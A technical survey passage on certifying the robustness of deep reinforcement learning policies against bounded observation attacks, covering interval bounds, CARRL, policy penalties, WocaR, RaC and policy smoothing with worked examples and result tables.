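Testing a policy against trained attackers cannot rule out a stronger attacker. For a single decision, a defender can avoid searching for attacks by calculating bounds on a neural network's output that hold for every permitted change to its input. This typically takes only a few times as long as running the network. Defenders use the bounds to choose safer actions, to train policies that react less to small changes, and to estimate how much reward a policy would get under attack.

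### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network with a range. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, is a standard component of neural networks. The outputs are the Q-values of two actions:

Q(a₁) = 2h₁ − h₂, Q(a₂) = 3 + h₂.

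If the agent observes (2, 1), then h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1. The Q-values are then 5 and 4, so an ordinary agent picks a₁.

Now suppose an attacker may have shifted each input by up to ε = 1. The true x₁ lies between 1 and 3, and the true x₂ between 0 and 2. Then x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 5, and x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 3. The ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and cuts the second to between 0 and 3. So Q(a₁) is at least 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, and Q(a₂) is at least 3.

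The bound on a₁ is valid but loose, because it combines h₁ = 1, which requires the input (1, 0), with h₂ = 3, which requires (3, 0). The true minimum of a₁ is 1, at (1, 0). In deeper networks, this kind of slack accumulates from layer to layer.

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs, by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

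uz/(u − l) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For h₂ the upper line is 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1). Substituting it gives Q(a₁) ≥ 1.25x₁ + 2.75x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.5 for all permitted inputs. For a₂ the lines give a looser lower bound than intervals do, 2.25 instead of 3, because the lower line goes below zero while a ReLU's output is never negative. If no unit's input can change sign, the lines coincide with the function and the bound is exact. Computing exact bounds in general is NP-complete.

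### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned these bounds into a rule for acting, which they call CARRL. Given an observation ŝ, the agent picks the action with the highest lower bound:

a = argmaxₐ Q_l(ŝ, a), with Q_l(ŝ, a) = A·ŝ + c − Σᵢ εᵢ|Aᵢ|.

A and c are the coefficients of the linear lower bound for that action. For a₁, A is (1.25, 2.75) and c is −0.75. Each input has its own limit εᵢ, which is useful when one input is an angle and another is a speed. In the example, CARRL picks a₂.

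The agent doesn't know the true state, but it can limit how much its choice costs. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the Q-value of the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most

maxₐ Q_u(ŝ, a) − Q_l(ŝ, chosen action),

where Q_u is the matching upper bound. In the example this is 9.25 − 2.25 = 7, while the true worst shortfall is 5. The certificate overstates the loss partly because it compares the best value in one possible state with the worst value in another.

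On CartPole, where the maximum return is 200, an attack that shifted each input by up to 0.075 cut an ordinary agent's return from 200 to 105. CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. Computing the bounds raised the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds, for a network with only two layers of four units.

In a simulation where a robot had to pass a pedestrian, CARRL reduced collisions, but its return dropped once ε exceeded about 0.2. At ε = 2 the robot ran away and never reached its goal. The bounds loosen as ε grows, and very cautious actions also take the robot into states unlike those it trained on. For ε below 0.1, a tighter bound that was slower to compute led to the same action more than 99 per cent of the time, so tightening the bounds would have changed little there.

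Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL on Pong, without bound propagation. The attacker could only move the ball's image down, by at most seven pixels, so the agent ran its network on each possible true position and took the minimum. This method is exact, but it protects only against that manipulation. In the other two environments, the attack took a single gradient step towards the action the network rated worst, assuming that the agent followed the ordinary rule. An attacker trained against CARRL itself would be a harder test, because it could exploit CARRL's tendency to run away.

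### Why a bound on a learned value is not a bound on return

CARRL's certificate applies to the network's output. Both papers assume that training has made this output equal to the optimal Q-function, which a deep network rarely achieves. If every output is within α of the true value, each lower bound must drop by α to hold for the true value, so CARRL still chooses the same action, but the certified shortfall grows by 2α. Nobody knows α for a typical deep network, and it is probably largest in unfamiliar states.

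Even a perfect Q-function assumes that the agent will act optimally on true observations after the current action, but a persistent attacker will also falsify the next observation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) object to per-step bounds because an action that looks safe now may lead to a state where the next attack does far more damage.

### Penalising changes in the policy

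Zhang and colleagues use the bounds during training. Their starting point is a limit on the damage from observation attacks:

max over s of { V(s) − V_wc(s) } ≤ C × max over s and ŝ of TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)).

V_wc is the value under the worst attack, ŝ ranges over the permitted observations in state s, and C is a constant. If the action probabilities barely change when the observation does, an attacker can do little harm. This is the reasoning behind the regulariser that made ATLA more robust, which adds a penalty κR to the training loss. For DQN, where a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the true state,

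R = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }.

The penalty stops falling once a* leads by at least c for every permitted observation. Suppose the true state in the two-input network is now (2, 1). With ε = 1, the attacker can display (1, 0), where a₂ leads by 3, so this state adds 3 to the penalty. With ε = 0.2, a₁ leads by at least 0.2 for every permitted observation. Bounding the difference between the two Q-values proves that no attack can change the action.

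With continuous actions, almost any change in the observation alters the action slightly, so the penalty limits the size of the change. For a deterministic policy it is proportional to

Σₛ max over ŝ of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖.

For PPO, which draws actions from a normal distribution, the penalty uses the squared change in the mean action, with each component divided by its variance.

The maximum over ŝ can be estimated with a gradient search or with network bounds. A gradient search may miss the worst observation. Network bounds give an upper bound on the true maximum, so reducing that bound also limits the true maximum. Pure interval propagation takes only about twice as much computation as running the network, but its loose bounds can make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues combine interval propagation with linear bounds.

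They compared the two approaches on Atari games, with attacks that could change each pixel by one grey level. Each cell lists the score without an attack, the score under a ten-step gradient attack, and the share of actions proved, using bounds, to stay the same under any allowed attack.

| Game | Penalty from gradient search | Penalty from network bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0% | 21.0 / 21.0 / 100% |
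| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 / 0% | 30.0 / 30.0 / 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 / 0% | 1,235 / 1,232 / 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 / 0% | 44,638 / 44,732 / 47.5% |

An undefended DQN's score on Pong fell under attack from 21 to −21, the worst possible. Both penalised agents kept a perfect score despite the attack, but only the agent trained with network bounds has a proof that other attacks of this size would also fail in the tested games. That agent scored about 4 points less on Freeway without an attack.

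### Learning a worst-case value

The policy penalty does not prevent risky plans. WocaR, the method of Liang and colleagues, addresses this by learning a second Q-function, Q_wc, that estimates the return when attacks continue. Let D(s) be the set of actions that an attacker can induce in the true state s by changing the observation. The training target for Q_wc(s, a) is

r + γ min over a′ in D(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′),

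and the network minimises its squared distance from this target. Suppose the next state is (2, 1) in the two-input example, the policy picks the action with the higher Q-value, and Q_wc rates a₁ and a₂ at 5 and 4. With ε = 1 the attacker can induce either action, so the target uses 4. With ε = 0.2 it can induce only a₁, and the target uses 5.

If the calculations are exact, repeating this update converges to the policy's true worst-case values. In practice, bounds on the policy network give a set that contains D(s) and possibly some other actions, which can only lower the result. WocaR then adds to the policy's ordinary loss the term

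−(1/N) Σₛ Σₐ π(a | s) Q_wc(s, a),

which favours actions that remain good under attack. It also penalises changes in the policy, weighting states by how much the choice of action matters there.

Unlike alternating training, WocaR needs no attacker and no additional experience. Liang and colleagues report that on Walker2d, WocaR earned 20 per cent more reward under the strongest attack than the version of ATLA with a director and an actor, and used about half the samples and half the time. The WocaR robot learned to lower its body, while the ATLA robot hopped on one leg.

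Unlike CARRL's bound, Q_wc accounts for future attacks. But Q_wc is a network fitted to samples, so it provides an estimate, not a certificate. With continuous actions, a gradient search for the minimum may miss it, which would make the estimate too optimistic.

### What the penalties have in common

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) relates these methods to the gap J(π) − J(π_wc), where J is the expected return and π_wc is the policy under the worst attack. The paper bounds this gap using the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s, and the average total variation distance T between π and π_wc. It also covers Radial, a 2021 method that computes the ordinary policy loss with the least favourable action probabilities that the network bounds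 allow.

| Method | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| Policy penalty | C₁T |
| Radial | −E[A] / (1 − γ) + C₂T |
| WocaR | −E[A_wc] / (1 − γ) + 2C₁T |

All averages are over the states that π visits without an attack. Radial averages the advantage over the actions of π_wc, and WocaR averages the worst-case advantage A_wc over the actions of π.

Every bound contains T, the quantity that the policy penalty reduces. In Radial's bound, the advantage term measures the harm from worse actions in the states the policy normally visits. The T term covers the attack's other effect, taking the agent to different states. This is a good reason to combine Radial with the policy penalty.

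The bound for WocaR explains less. By a standard identity, E[A_wc]/(1 − γ) equals the gap, so the bound amounts to gap ≤ −gap + 2C₁T, which is the policy-penalty bound rearranged. Its advantage term falls as the gap widens, so the bound gives no reason to expect WocaR's loss to help. Another theorem in the paper does give one, guaranteeing that an update improves the worst-case return if the new policy's actions have a high enough A_wc, calculated for the old policy, to outweigh T and the size of the update.

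The constants are very large. Andam and colleagues correct the one in Zhang and colleagues' theorem to C₁ = 2 max|r| / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C₁ is 20,000, although no policy's discounted return can exceed 100. The policy-penalty bound is therefore uninformative unless T is below 0.005. The bound gives a reason to reduce T, but it rarely gives a useful figure for the loss under attack.

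Most methods fix the weight of the penalty, λ, after trying several values. Andam and colleagues set a tolerated gap Δ instead, as a fraction of the current return, and adjust the weight after each batch of experience:

λ ← max{0, λ + ν(estimated bound − Δ)},

where ν is a step size. They call this approach RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA uses the policy-penalty bound and RaC-Radial uses Radial's. RaC-Mono instead tries to keep the worst-case return from falling between updates. All three omit the terms for the size of each update and estimate the constants from recent episodes, so the constraint may not hold.

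The experiments used the same training length and number of attackers as the tests of Advis, and the policy-penalty scores come from those tests. Each cell shows the return without an attack, then the lowest average return across the three families of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
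| WocaR with policy penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial with policy penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the policy penalty made both WocaR and Radial more robust on every robot. On Walker2d, WocaR and the policy penalty each failed alone, but the combination worked well. The plain WocaR results appear to come from the worst-case value term alone, without the weighted penalty that Liang and colleagues included, so they understate the original method.

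A RaC method had the best worst-case score on each robot, although its 1,487 on Hopper is slightly below the 1,569 that Advis earned. The tolerance did not cap losses. RaC-Radial, trained on Hopper with a tolerance of 20 per cent, lost 43 per cent of its return under attack. Andam and colleagues trained each method with several settings and reported the agent that did best under attack, so a designer who trains only once may get a less robust policy.

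### From single steps to whole episodes

If bounds certify every action in an episode, an attack within the limit cannot change the episode or its return. Zhang and colleagues achieved this on Pong, but only for the starting conditions they tested.

A single uncertified step can remove the guarantee on an agent's return. Suppose a robot walks along a cliff for 100 steps and bounds certify 99 of its actions. If the attacker can turn the robot towards the edge at the remaining step, the other 99 certificates don't guarantee its return, because they apply to states on the original path, which the robot may never reach.

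To certify the return anyway, an analyst would have to follow every action the attacker might induce. With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, there are mⁿ paths to check (the paper prints nᵐ). In a 1,000-step episode of RoadRunner, about 525 steps would be uncertified, and two possible actions at each would give about 10¹⁵⁸ paths. The number is higher if the new paths contain more uncertified steps than the original one. When the environment is random, each path also branches over chance events.

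A table avoids this growth because paths that reach the same state merge, and the Bellman equation needs only one value for that state. With camera images, two paths rarely reach exactly the same state. WocaR's value network generalises across similar states, but its estimates come without a proof.

With continuous actions, bounds can prove only that each action stays close to the original one. Turning this into a bound on return requires knowing how the environment responds. If small differences between states grow by 10 per cent per step, they are nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and the certificates for the original states no longer apply. Most methods that certify total reward instead add random noise to the observations, as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes.

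## Policy smoothing and its guarantee on total reward

Per-step bounds give little information about an episode's return once an attacker can change even one action. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change. In Pong, for instance, the agent's move matters a lot when the ball is about to reach its paddle but hardly at all when the ball is moving away, so an attacker can often change moves without affecting the score.

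### The smoothed policy and the attacker's budget

The defence is to add random noise to every observation before the policy sees it. For a policy π and an observation o, the smoothed policy is

π̄(· | o) = π(· | o + δ), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

At every step, the agent adds new, independent noise to each number in the observation, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It still runs its network only once per step, so acting takes almost no extra computation.

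The attacker adds a perturbation ε_t to the observation at step t, before the noise. Its perturbations must satisfy

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where ‖ε_t‖ is the square root of the sum of squared changes to that observation. Most attacks in the last two sections had a separate limit at each step. Here the attacker has one budget for the whole episode and can save it for the moments that matter. With B = 5, it can spend 3 at one step and 4 at another, or all 5 at once. It may know the policy, the true state and all the noise so far, but it can't predict noise that the agent has not yet drawn.

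### The certificate for image classifiers

The idea of policy smoothing comes from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of an image and return the class that the network picks most often.

The noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud centred on the image. An attack that moves the image by a distance B moves the whole cloud by B without changing its shape. If the network picks the right class with probability p in the original cloud, the certificate has to give a lower bound on that probability in the shifted one.

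The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives the answer. Of all the sets of outcomes that have probability p under one distribution, the set with the lowest probability under a second distribution contains the outcomes that the second makes least likely relative to the first. For two clouds of the same shape, these are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The right class therefore keeps a probability of at least

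Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With two classes, the vote can't change while this is above one half.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds for networks of any size. But the noise reduces accuracy when there is no attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this accuracy fell from 67 per cent at σ = 0.25 to 44 per cent at σ = 1.

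### Why the classifier proof fails for an agent

An agent sees a sequence of observations, and the attacker can react to the noise in earlier ones. For example, suppose there are two steps and each observation is a single number whose true value is 0. The attacker does not change the first observation, and the agent's first action reveals whether its noisy value was positive or negative. The attacker then adds B to the second observation if the first noisy value was positive and subtracts B if it was negative.

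We can plot the two noisy observations as a point in a plane. Without an attack, the points form a round cloud centred on the origin. Under attack, the right half of the cloud moves up by B and the left half moves down by B. The attacked cloud is not Gaussian, but its centre is still the origin. The distance between the two centres is therefore zero, the same as with no attack, even though the attacker has used its entire budget.

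The example also suggests a solution. If we flip the left half of the plane upside down, the clean cloud stays the same because it is symmetric. The attacked cloud becomes an ordinary Gaussian shifted up by B, just as if the adaptive attack had been a fixed shift of that size.

### Reducing every attack to one shift

Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of steps, which they call the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma. An episode is a success if a chosen event happens, such as winning the game, and p is the probability of success without an attack.

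The proof first shows that it is enough to consider deterministic attackers, whose perturbation at each step is a fixed function of what has happened so far. A random attacker is equivalent to picking a deterministic attacker at random, and at least one of those deterministic attackers does at least as much damage as the random attacker does on average.

Next comes the ratio that the Neyman–Pearson lemma needs, the likelihood of an episode with the attacker divided by its likelihood without. Write ηᵢ = εᵢ + δᵢ for the total change to observation i. Once the history and these changes are fixed, the environment and the policy behave in the same way whether or not an attacker is present. All their probabilities cancel, which leaves only the noise:

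ratio = exp( Σ (2ηᵢ·εᵢ − ‖εᵢ‖²) / 2σ² ).

The attacker can also spend any leftover budget at the final step, since a larger shift there never raises the worst-case probability of success.

The last part of the proof works backwards and merges perturbations two at a time. If everything before the last two steps is fixed, the attacker has already settled the earlier of the two perturbations. The direction of the later one may depend on the noise in between, but its size is known because it uses up the remaining budget. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the size matters in the worst case. The two perturbations are then equivalent to a single one at the earlier step, with a size given by Pythagoras's theorem. For example, perturbations of size 3 and 4 become one of size 5.

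Repeating the merger moves the whole budget to the first step, where it changes a single number in the first observation by B. Nothing else differs from a clean episode, so the problem is now the one that Cohen and colleagues solved:

P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The formula is the same as for images, so reacting to the noise gains the attacker nothing in the worst case. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) reached a parallel result for classifiers that examine an image in several noisy steps, where each step can depend on the results of earlier ones. They used differential privacy, which limits how much a noisy output can reveal about its input. For Gaussian noise, the limits for successive steps combine as the square root of a sum of squares, just as perturbations do here. Their theorem fixes the noise level of each step in advance, whereas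 the attacker in policy smoothing can decide how to divide its budget during the episode.

### A worked example

Suppose a smoothed agent succeeds in 9,640 of 10,000 clean episodes, or 96.4 per cent. The true success rate could be slightly lower. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the error in a distribution estimated from samples, gives a margin of

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.0136

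at 95 per cent confidence, so p is about 0.95. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, the certified rate at B = σ is Φ(0.645), or 0.74.

| Attack budget B | Certified success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5σ | 0.87 |
| σ | 0.74 |
| 2σ | 0.36 |
| 3σ | 0.09 |

The DKW inequality bounds the whole distribution of returns at once, but this example needs a confidence bound for only a single success rate. Using one gives a p of about 0.961 and raises the certified rates at σ and 2σ to 0.78 and 0.41.

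Even an agent that never fails gets a limited certificate, because a finite number of episodes can't prove a success rate of exactly 1. After 100 clean episodes without a failure, the designer can certify a success rate of one half for budgets up to about 1.9σ. After 10,000 the limit is 3.4σ, and after a million it is 4.5σ.

To cover much larger budgets, the designer has to raise σ, which usually makes the agent worse at its task. The next table uses invented numbers, which ignore sampling error, for an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time with σ = 0.2 and 90 per cent with σ = 0.4.

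| Attack budget B | Certified rate, σ = 0.2 | Certified rate, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The noisier agent has the better certificate only for budgets above about 0.42. As when choosing the radius of a robust MDP, the designer has to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for.

### From success rates to graded returns

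Many tasks have more than two possible outcomes. Kumar and colleagues handle these by treating "the return is at least x" as a success and applying the bound separately at every threshold x. If returns are never negative, the expected return is the area under the curve of P(return ≥ x), so the area under the certified curve is a lower bound on the expected return under attack:

E[return under attack] ≥ ∫ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − B/σ) dx, for x from 0 upwards.

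Here p(x) is the lower confidence bound on the clean probability of a return of at least x.

For example, an agent that earns 20 in 80 per cent of clean episodes, 10 in 15 per cent and nothing in the rest has a mean total reward of 17.5. It earns at least 10 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.80. At B = σ these probabilities fall to 0.74 and 0.44, so the certified mean is 10 × 0.74 + 10 × 0.44, or about 11.8. At B = 2σ it is about 4.8.

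A cruder calculation that uses only the mean, which is 0.875 of the maximum, certifies 11.2 at σ and 4.0 at 2σ. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, developed the threshold method for the confidence scores of image classifiers because averaging the scores discards information about their distribution.

If returns can be negative, the designer must know the lowest possible return and measure returns from that minimum. Samples alone can't establish the minimum, because a disaster too rare to appear in 10,000 episodes may become common under attack. By the same theory, at B = 2σ, an event that occurs in 0.01 per cent of clean episodes can occur in up to 4.3 per cent of attacked ones.

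### What takes the place of a transition model

Unlike a robust Bellman update, policy smoothing does not need the nominal transition probabilities or an estimate of them, because they cancel in the likelihood ratio. For the same reason, it also applies to non-Markov environments, agents that see only part of the state, and policies that use memory or continuous actions.

The method doesn't need a table either. It estimates only the distribution of a single number, the return, so the number of episodes required for a given confidence margin doesn't depend on the number of states. It is the same for an agent that sees 7,056 pixels as for one that sees four numbers.

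The guarantee requires many clean episodes in the environment where the agent will operate, played by the finished policy with the same noise. A certificate from a simulator applies only to that simulator. If the real environment is harder and p falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the certified rate at B = σ falls from 0.74 to 0.61. The attack budget doesn't cover such changes, since it limits only changes to observations. Collecting the episodes may also be slow outside a simulator. A physical robot that takes a minute per episode would need about a week of continuous operation to complete 10,000.

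The policy must also work well under noise, since a low p gives only a weak guarantee. Kumar and colleagues therefore add noise during training as well as in use. Adding it only after training can greatly reduce performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) applied Cohen and colleagues' smoothing to several trained path-finding policies. With σ = 0.10, success without an attack fell to about 65 per cent for all of them, so the paper recommends using the policies without smoothing, although the certificate then no longer applies.

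### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two control problems and two Atari games.

| Task | What the agent sees | Length of an episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | four numbers | up to 200 steps | 1 for each step the pole stays up |
| Mountain Car | position and velocity | up to 999 steps | 1 if the car reaches its goal, otherwise 0 |
| Freeway | 84 by 84 image | 250 steps | the game score |
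| One-round Pong | 84 by 84 image | about 100 steps | 1 if the agent scores first, otherwise 0 |

In Mountain Car the action is a continuous acceleration, which rules out certificates that the agent will choose the same action. The agents combine several recent frames, and the attacker may change each frame only once, when it first arrives. This threat model excludes attackers who can later rewrite frames in the agent's memory.

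Kumar and colleagues compute the certificates from 10,000 episodes for each agent, at 95 per cent confidence. On their hardware, this takes about half an hour for Cartpole and nearly four hours for Freeway.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked ordinary agents trained without noise. For agents that choose among discrete actions, the attack searches for the smallest change to the observation that will make the agent choose a bad action. It uses its budget only when the agent's Q-network assigns that action a much lower value than the best one, which concentrates the attack on critical moments. They tried several thresholds for this gap and reported results for the most damaging one.

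On Cartpole and one-round Pong, the ordinary agents earned less reward under this attack than the smoothed agents are certified to earn under any attack with the same budget. This is stronger evidence than comparing the two kinds of agent under attack because, apart from sampling error, a better attack could only widen the gap. Kumar and colleagues do not claim the same for Freeway or Mountain Car, and they do not compare their agents with others trained to be robust.

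The size of the advantage depends on which ordinary agent is used for comparison. On Cartpole, an agent that used five frames was much easier to attack than one that used a single frame, probably because the attacker had 20 inputs to exploit instead of four. At large attack budgets, the certified reward was still higher than the reward of the single-frame agent under attack.

Attacks on the smoothed agents had much less effect than the certificates allow. The attacker averaged the Q-values over 128 random draws of noise and looked for an observation that would change the action with the highest average. But the agent acts on a single draw, so it may choose a different action from the one with the highest average Q-value. Kumar and colleagues say they can't tell whether the certificate is loose or the attack is weak. An attacker trained on the noisy agent's behaviour would be a stronger test.

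These budgets are hard to compare with the per-pixel limits in the previous section. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 1 can turn one pixel from black to white once per episode. An attacker who can change every pixel by one grey level at each of 100 steps needs a budget of about 3.3. To guarantee a success rate of even one half against that attacker, an agent with p = 0.95 would need noise with a standard deviation of σ = 2, twice the difference between black and white. Network bounds certified a Pong agent's actions against changes of one grey level per pixel. Policy smoothing is better suited to attacks that are larger but less frequent.

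### The best possible bound, and a loose one

No certificate based only on p, σ and B can be better. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a one-step game. The policy uses only the first number in its observation and picks the winning action if that number plus the noise is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the agent wins with probability p. An attacker who raises the number by B then lowers the winning probability to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

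The bound for graded returns is the best possible in the same sense. In a one-step game where the return falls steadily as the first number rises, the same attack reaches the bound at every threshold simultaneously.

Real tasks seldom resemble these games, because one number in the first observation rarely decides the whole episode and a policy can often recover from one mistake. The proof shows that no attack on any game can do better than spending the entire budget at the first step does in the worst game. It doesn't imply that an attacker should do this in an actual game. A tighter certificate has to use more information about the environment or the policy. *CROP* (2021), for example, also searches through the actions that an attacker could induce.

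### Why the guarantee fades in longer games

The method failed on full games of Pong, which continue until one side has scored 21 points. The certified reward was no longer higher than what the ordinary agent earned under attack. The bound allows for a worst case in which one perturbation ruins all future rewards, but in Pong a lost point has little effect on the next, because only the paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over.

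For example, if an agent wins each of 21 independent rounds with probability 0.95 when there is no attack, and an attacker uses a budget of σ in each round, a separate certificate for each round would guarantee a winning rate of 0.74. Over the whole game, the attacker uses a budget of √21 × σ, or about 4.6σ. At that budget, the certificate for an event that has probability 0.95 without an attack guarantees a probability of only about 0.002. Keeping the guarantee at 0.74 would require 4.6 times as much noise, but the agent's tolerance for noise doesn't grow with the length of the game.

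Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, suggest that this dependence on length may be unavoidable when each decision can depend on everything that came before. They prove a bound without it for models that process a stream of data, such as speech, and use only the latest w items. If the attacker changes each item by ε on average, the model's average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by at most

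w × erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of Φ. With w = 5 and ε = 0.1σ, the loss is at most 0.20, however long the stream. This works because the model's answers don't affect what arrives next. An agent's actions do, so giving its policy a short memory is not enough to obtain the same guarantee. A wrong turn can affect rewards long after the observation that caused it has left the window.

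## Improving smoothed policies and widening their certificates

Policy smoothing certifies total reward for almost any environment, but it uses no information about which decisions matter. It also covers only one way of measuring an attack, and its usual training method is not designed to improve the certificate. Later work has tried to fix each of these weaknesses.

### Certifying single actions

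*CROP* smooths the Q-function instead of the policy. The agent averages each action's Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation, then takes the action with the highest average. This requires running the network many times per decision, compared with once for policy smoothing, but the action no longer depends on a single random draw.

Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best two actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. No change to the observation smaller than

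r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the action. If Q-values run from 0 to 10 and the best two averages are 8 and 6, r is about 0.29σ. Raising σ does not always help, because heavier noise also brings the averages closer together.

For a trained network, nobody knows the true range of Q-values. *CROP* estimates it from a sample of states and clips the network's output to that range. The certificate then holds even if the estimate is wrong, as long as the agent acts on the clipped values. But an unnecessarily wide range reduces r. In the example, assuming a range of 0 to 20 would lower it from 0.29σ to 0.14σ. Sampling error has a smaller effect, lowering r from 0.29σ to 0.26σ with 10,000 noisy copies and a 95 per cent bound on each average.

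### From actions to total reward

In *CROP* the attacker can make a change of size ε at every step, so over H steps the total size can reach B = ε√H. Two of its certificates for total reward use global smoothing, which treats total reward as a function of all the noise in an episode. The agent acts on one noisy observation per step, as in policy smoothing.

The mean bound subtracts √(2/π) × (J_max − J_min) × B/σ from the average return without an attack, where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. The percentile bound guarantees that the p-th percentile of returns under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without one, with

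p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The table shows both applied to the agent from the previous section that earns 20 in 80 per cent of clean episodes, 10 in 15 per cent and nothing in the rest. It does not account for sampling error.

| Total attack size B | Mean bound | Mean from policy smoothing | Percentile bound on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 9.5 | 15.1 | 20 |
| σ | 1.5 | 11.8 | 10 |
| 2σ | below zero | 4.8 | 0 |

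The mean bound is weak because it uses only the average and the range of returns. Its constant is also twice as large as it needs to be. With the smallest valid constant, the bounds would be 13.5, 9.5 and 1.5, still lower than those from policy smoothing.

Both proofs assume that the attacker fixes all its perturbations in advance, but a real attacker can react to earlier noise. Both bounds still hold against such an attacker. The percentile bound holds because the adaptive lemma of Kumar and colleagues covers any event, including "the return is at least x", and the mean bound holds because it is looser than the bound from policy smoothing. Both bounds require only that the designer can run many episodes in the environment.

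The third certificate, local smoothing, goes back to the averaged Q-values and searches through trajectories. The radius formula also works for lower-ranked actions. If a third action has an average of 3, an attacker needs a change of at least 0.68σ to induce it, so an attack of size 0.5σ can induce the second action but not the third. The algorithm builds a tree of the trajectories that result from every action the attacker could induce and reports the lowest return. It then raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and extends the tree, so one search gives a bound for each attack size.

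This search needs much more from the environment. Each action must lead to a single next state, the actions must be few enough to list, and the designer needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. The result applies only to the state where the search starts. An attacker gains nothing by reacting to events, because the tree already contains every path the attacker could cause. The number of paths can still grow exponentially, although skipping repeated states and unpromising branches helps.

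*CROP* compared nine training methods. On Freeway, Radial had the largest certified radii at every noise level, and noise up to σ = 1 was tolerable. On Pong, the policy penalty with network bounds did best, but most methods needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03. The trajectory search on Pong certified a positive reward only for small attacks. When the search succeeded, its bound often equalled the return under an actual attack, so no tighter bound was possible. Some methods that earned the same return under attack had very different certificates. For agents trained with ordinary Gaussian noise, raising σ barely improved the certificates on Freeway.

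### Bounding the mean by optimisation

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound the mean return by treating an attack as a change in the probability distribution over whole episodes. The attack budget and the noise level limit how far this distribution can move. The problem then has the same form as the inner step of a robust Bellman update, with an episode's return J in place of the value of the next state:

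worst mean = max over λ > 0 and η of { η − λρ − λ E[f*((η − J)/λ)] }.

Here ρ limits the distance between the two distributions, and the average is over episodes without an attack. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to choose λ and η, and 10,000 new ones to estimate the average with a margin for sampling error. Solving the optimisation takes a few hundredths of a second per budget, so running the episodes takes up nearly all the time.

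Different distance measures cover different attacks. The original certificate uses the ℓ₂ norm. Mu and colleagues add certificates for attacks on observations measured by the ℓ₁ norm (the sum of absolute changes) and attacks on actions measured by the ℓ₀ norm (the number of actions changed).

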